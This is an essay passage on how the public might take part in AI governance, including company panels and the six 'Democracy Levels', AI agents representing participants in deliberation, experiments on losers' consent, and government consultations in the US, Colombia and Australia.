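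Outsiders also need power inside and around the company to be divided, so that somebody can check its leaders. It is hard to secure this through formal rules alone. In 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned after employees threatened to resign and investors objected. Advisory bodies are even less secure. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owners. Cohen and Suzor therefore favour several partly independent bodies that check one another and are protected from arbitrary dismissal. A panel of the public normally has no such protection, since it ends when the company stops paying for it.

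Finally, outsiders need information that the company doesn't control. A panel that hears only from the company's own experts may not discover what they left out. Outside groups could help by taking part in audits and publishing what they find.

Organised groups have failings too. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that companies pay more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue. Some people have no organisation to speak for them, such as those who have been suicidal and told nobody. A random survey can reach some of them when a movement can't.

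The danger is that a company will use a sample to dismiss a movement. Suppose a union of data workers objects to the conditions in which its members label violent images, and the company replies with a poll showing that 70% of Americans approve of its safety work. Even if the poll were accurate, it wouldn't address the union's objection. Cohen and Suzor want companies to combine participation with contestation, and a sensible first step would be to let unions and campaign groups put questions to the panel themselves.

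### Handing over power by degrees

One reply to these objections is that advice can improve a decision even when the company is free to ignore it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic used one clause of the constitution written by its American sample to train a model that it released. This was only one of 75 clauses, and Anthropic chose it. Still, if the clause made the model better, users benefited whether or not the process was democratic.

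Another reply is that a company can give up part of its power. Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale of six "Democracy Levels", inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Both scales describe a gradual transfer of control. The table applies their definitions to the photograph rule.

| Level | What the democratic process does | How the photograph rule would work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rule alone |
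| 1 | Informs the company, when the company asks and on a question it chooses | A panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set in advance | A panel writes the rule, and the company can reject it only on the grounds it has already stated |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rule takes effect if it is lawful, technically possible and within the panel's remit |
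| 4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition is met, and is binding | Every new model that can describe photographs triggers a panel |
| 5 | Governs itself, through bodies that check one another | Democratic bodies, and not the company, decide when and how to hold panels |

The best-known company exercises are near the bottom of the scale. Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 experiment as a move from Level 0 to Level 1. They say it could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's Community Forums are at Level 1. By the same definitions, so is OpenAI's 2025 study, because its staff decided what to do with the results.

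Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. It is at Level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings are regular and binding. Its advice on broader policy is not binding, so that is at Level 1. Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative, yet the company's representative forums have only an advisory role.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 also address different complaints about company control. From Level 3 the company can no longer ignore the answer, and from Level 4 it must also ask in the first place. It keeps considerable control over the subject and the procedure until Level 5.

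Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend that companies rush to hand over as much power as possible. If the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits the company to a bad decision. They suggest first checking the quality of the process, the company's ability to keep its promise, and whether the public trusts the arrangement. A company can also transfer different amounts of power over different subjects, or make a decision binding for only two years. They think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision has effects on third parties that they can't easily avoid and that are large enough to justify the cost. The photograph rule may well qualify, because strangers in the pictures can't opt out of another person's use of the chatbot.

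The scale leaves the choice of population to the organisers, who have to specify a "constituent population" before the process begins. Their choice matters more as the level rises. If 1,000 Americans overlook a problem that matters in India, a company at Level 1 can correct the mistake, but a company at Level 3 would have promised not to.

Moving up the scale also makes Lafont's objection more serious, because a binding panel, unlike an advisory one, requires deference from everyone outside it. Farrell complains that panels have too little power, and Lafont that their power would lack authorisation, so a company can't satisfy both simply by giving its panel more power. An elected legislature could create the panel and define its powers, which would at least give voters in that country some control over it, but people elsewhere would still have none.

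### AI agents as stand-ins

Consulting people more often, or on more technical subjects, would take more of their time than most can spare. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether an AI agent could take part on a person's behalf. They recruited Americans from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 746. Each person went through three processes in random order, and the task in each was to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic, such as privacy.

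| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public | 7.6 |
| AI representative | An agent interviewed the person, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget without a debate | 6.1 |

The researchers report that the AI representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness was small enough to be due to chance. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The 68% matches a questionnaire that people completed after each process, but the representatives closed only a little over half of the gap on the ratings in the table, and about 40% on ratings given during the discussions. Most participants preferred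 to take part themselves, and one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

These results don't show that agents are nearly as good as a citizens' assembly, because the participant was the only human in each "direct discussion". When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but none of them had experienced such a discussion in the study.

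Agents can also make representation unequal in new ways. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 debates among agents representing simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. Two people with one seat each could therefore have unequal power because one had a better model or knew to ask for a stubborn agent. Organisers could give everyone the same model and instructions, but a single company's product would then represent the whole public.

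Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies can't share with ordinary participants. This might allow public input on documents such as the unredacted version of Anthropic's safety roadmap. But the people represented couldn't tell whether their agents had argued well, because they wouldn't see the information the agents were given. Anyone who already worries that companies control the information would have more reason to worry.

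### Accepting a decision that went the wrong way

Democracy depends on the losers of a vote accepting the result, which political scientists call *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing from other participants makes losing easier to accept. In the study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half spoke with an AI that interviewed them for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half saw a display that arranged other people by their likely support for each proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences.

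Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had arranged this and chosen which people the display showed so that the average opinion matched the result.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. Their willingness to comply rose by about half as much, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their support for the policies hardly changed. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. With about 45 people in each group, the size of this difference is uncertain, but it gives companies reason to doubt that consultation will make unpopular decisions easier to accept.

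The experiment also shows why feeling fairly treated doesn't prove that anyone had a right to decide. People trusted the decision more after hearing the recordings, although the recordings gave them no better reason to accept it, since nothing they or the other participants said could have changed it. One participant who hadn't heard the recordings called the process "rigged", and was closer to the truth than the people who trusted it. A company could raise approval in the same way by adding moving testimony to a decision it had already made.

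Being heard can still matter for its own sake. Wielinga and Buijsman's *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) reviews evidence that people care about having a chance to speak and whether the decision-maker is willing to consider their needs. In one experiment, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought it fairer when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. They may have valued having a say, or the discussion may have convinced them that the original division was the best available.

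Wielinga and Buijsman argue that listening to the people whose lives an AI system will affect is part of treating them as equals, even if it doesn't improve the system. They also say organisers must take what they hear seriously. So a company that reports how many participants felt heard should also report what their answers could have changed. Level 2 would help, because the company would have to state its grounds for a veto before it knew the result.

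### When governments ask

Governments can ignore the public too. *Lost in Translation* compares three official consultations on AI, all of which were open calls for comments rather than samples.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights anyone can download | A national roadmap for AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time allowed for comments | About five weeks in 2024 | Just over a week in 2024 | About two months in 2023 |
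| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| Visible effect | No explanation of how comments influenced the report | Claimed improvements, but did not identify changes | A published reply and a temporary expert group |

The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and included the relevant ones, but it had not marked any changes. Australia did the most, holding roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants and connecting specific concerns to planned measures in its reply. Even so, *Lost in Translation* does not classify any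 of the three governments as responsive.

This makes it harder to blame weak uptake on the profit motive alone. Officials also have deadlines, drafts they have written and experts they already trust. A representative sample would have corrected the narrow range of respondents in Colombia, but it would not have made the ministry do more with the answers in six days.

People have more ways to challenge a government that doesn't listen than a company that doesn't. The Australian consultation overlapped with the final report of a public inquiry into Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully used automated tools to claim back welfare payments. Cohen and Suzor describe how the scheme's errors came to light through complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation and several parliamentary inquiries. People with a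 grievance, rather than a sample of the public, kept pressing the issue, and some of the institutions they turned to had the power to demand answers. Someone who objects to a chatbot's default can complain to the company or go to the press, but usually has no ombudsman to investigate and, unless the company has broken a law, no case to bring to court.
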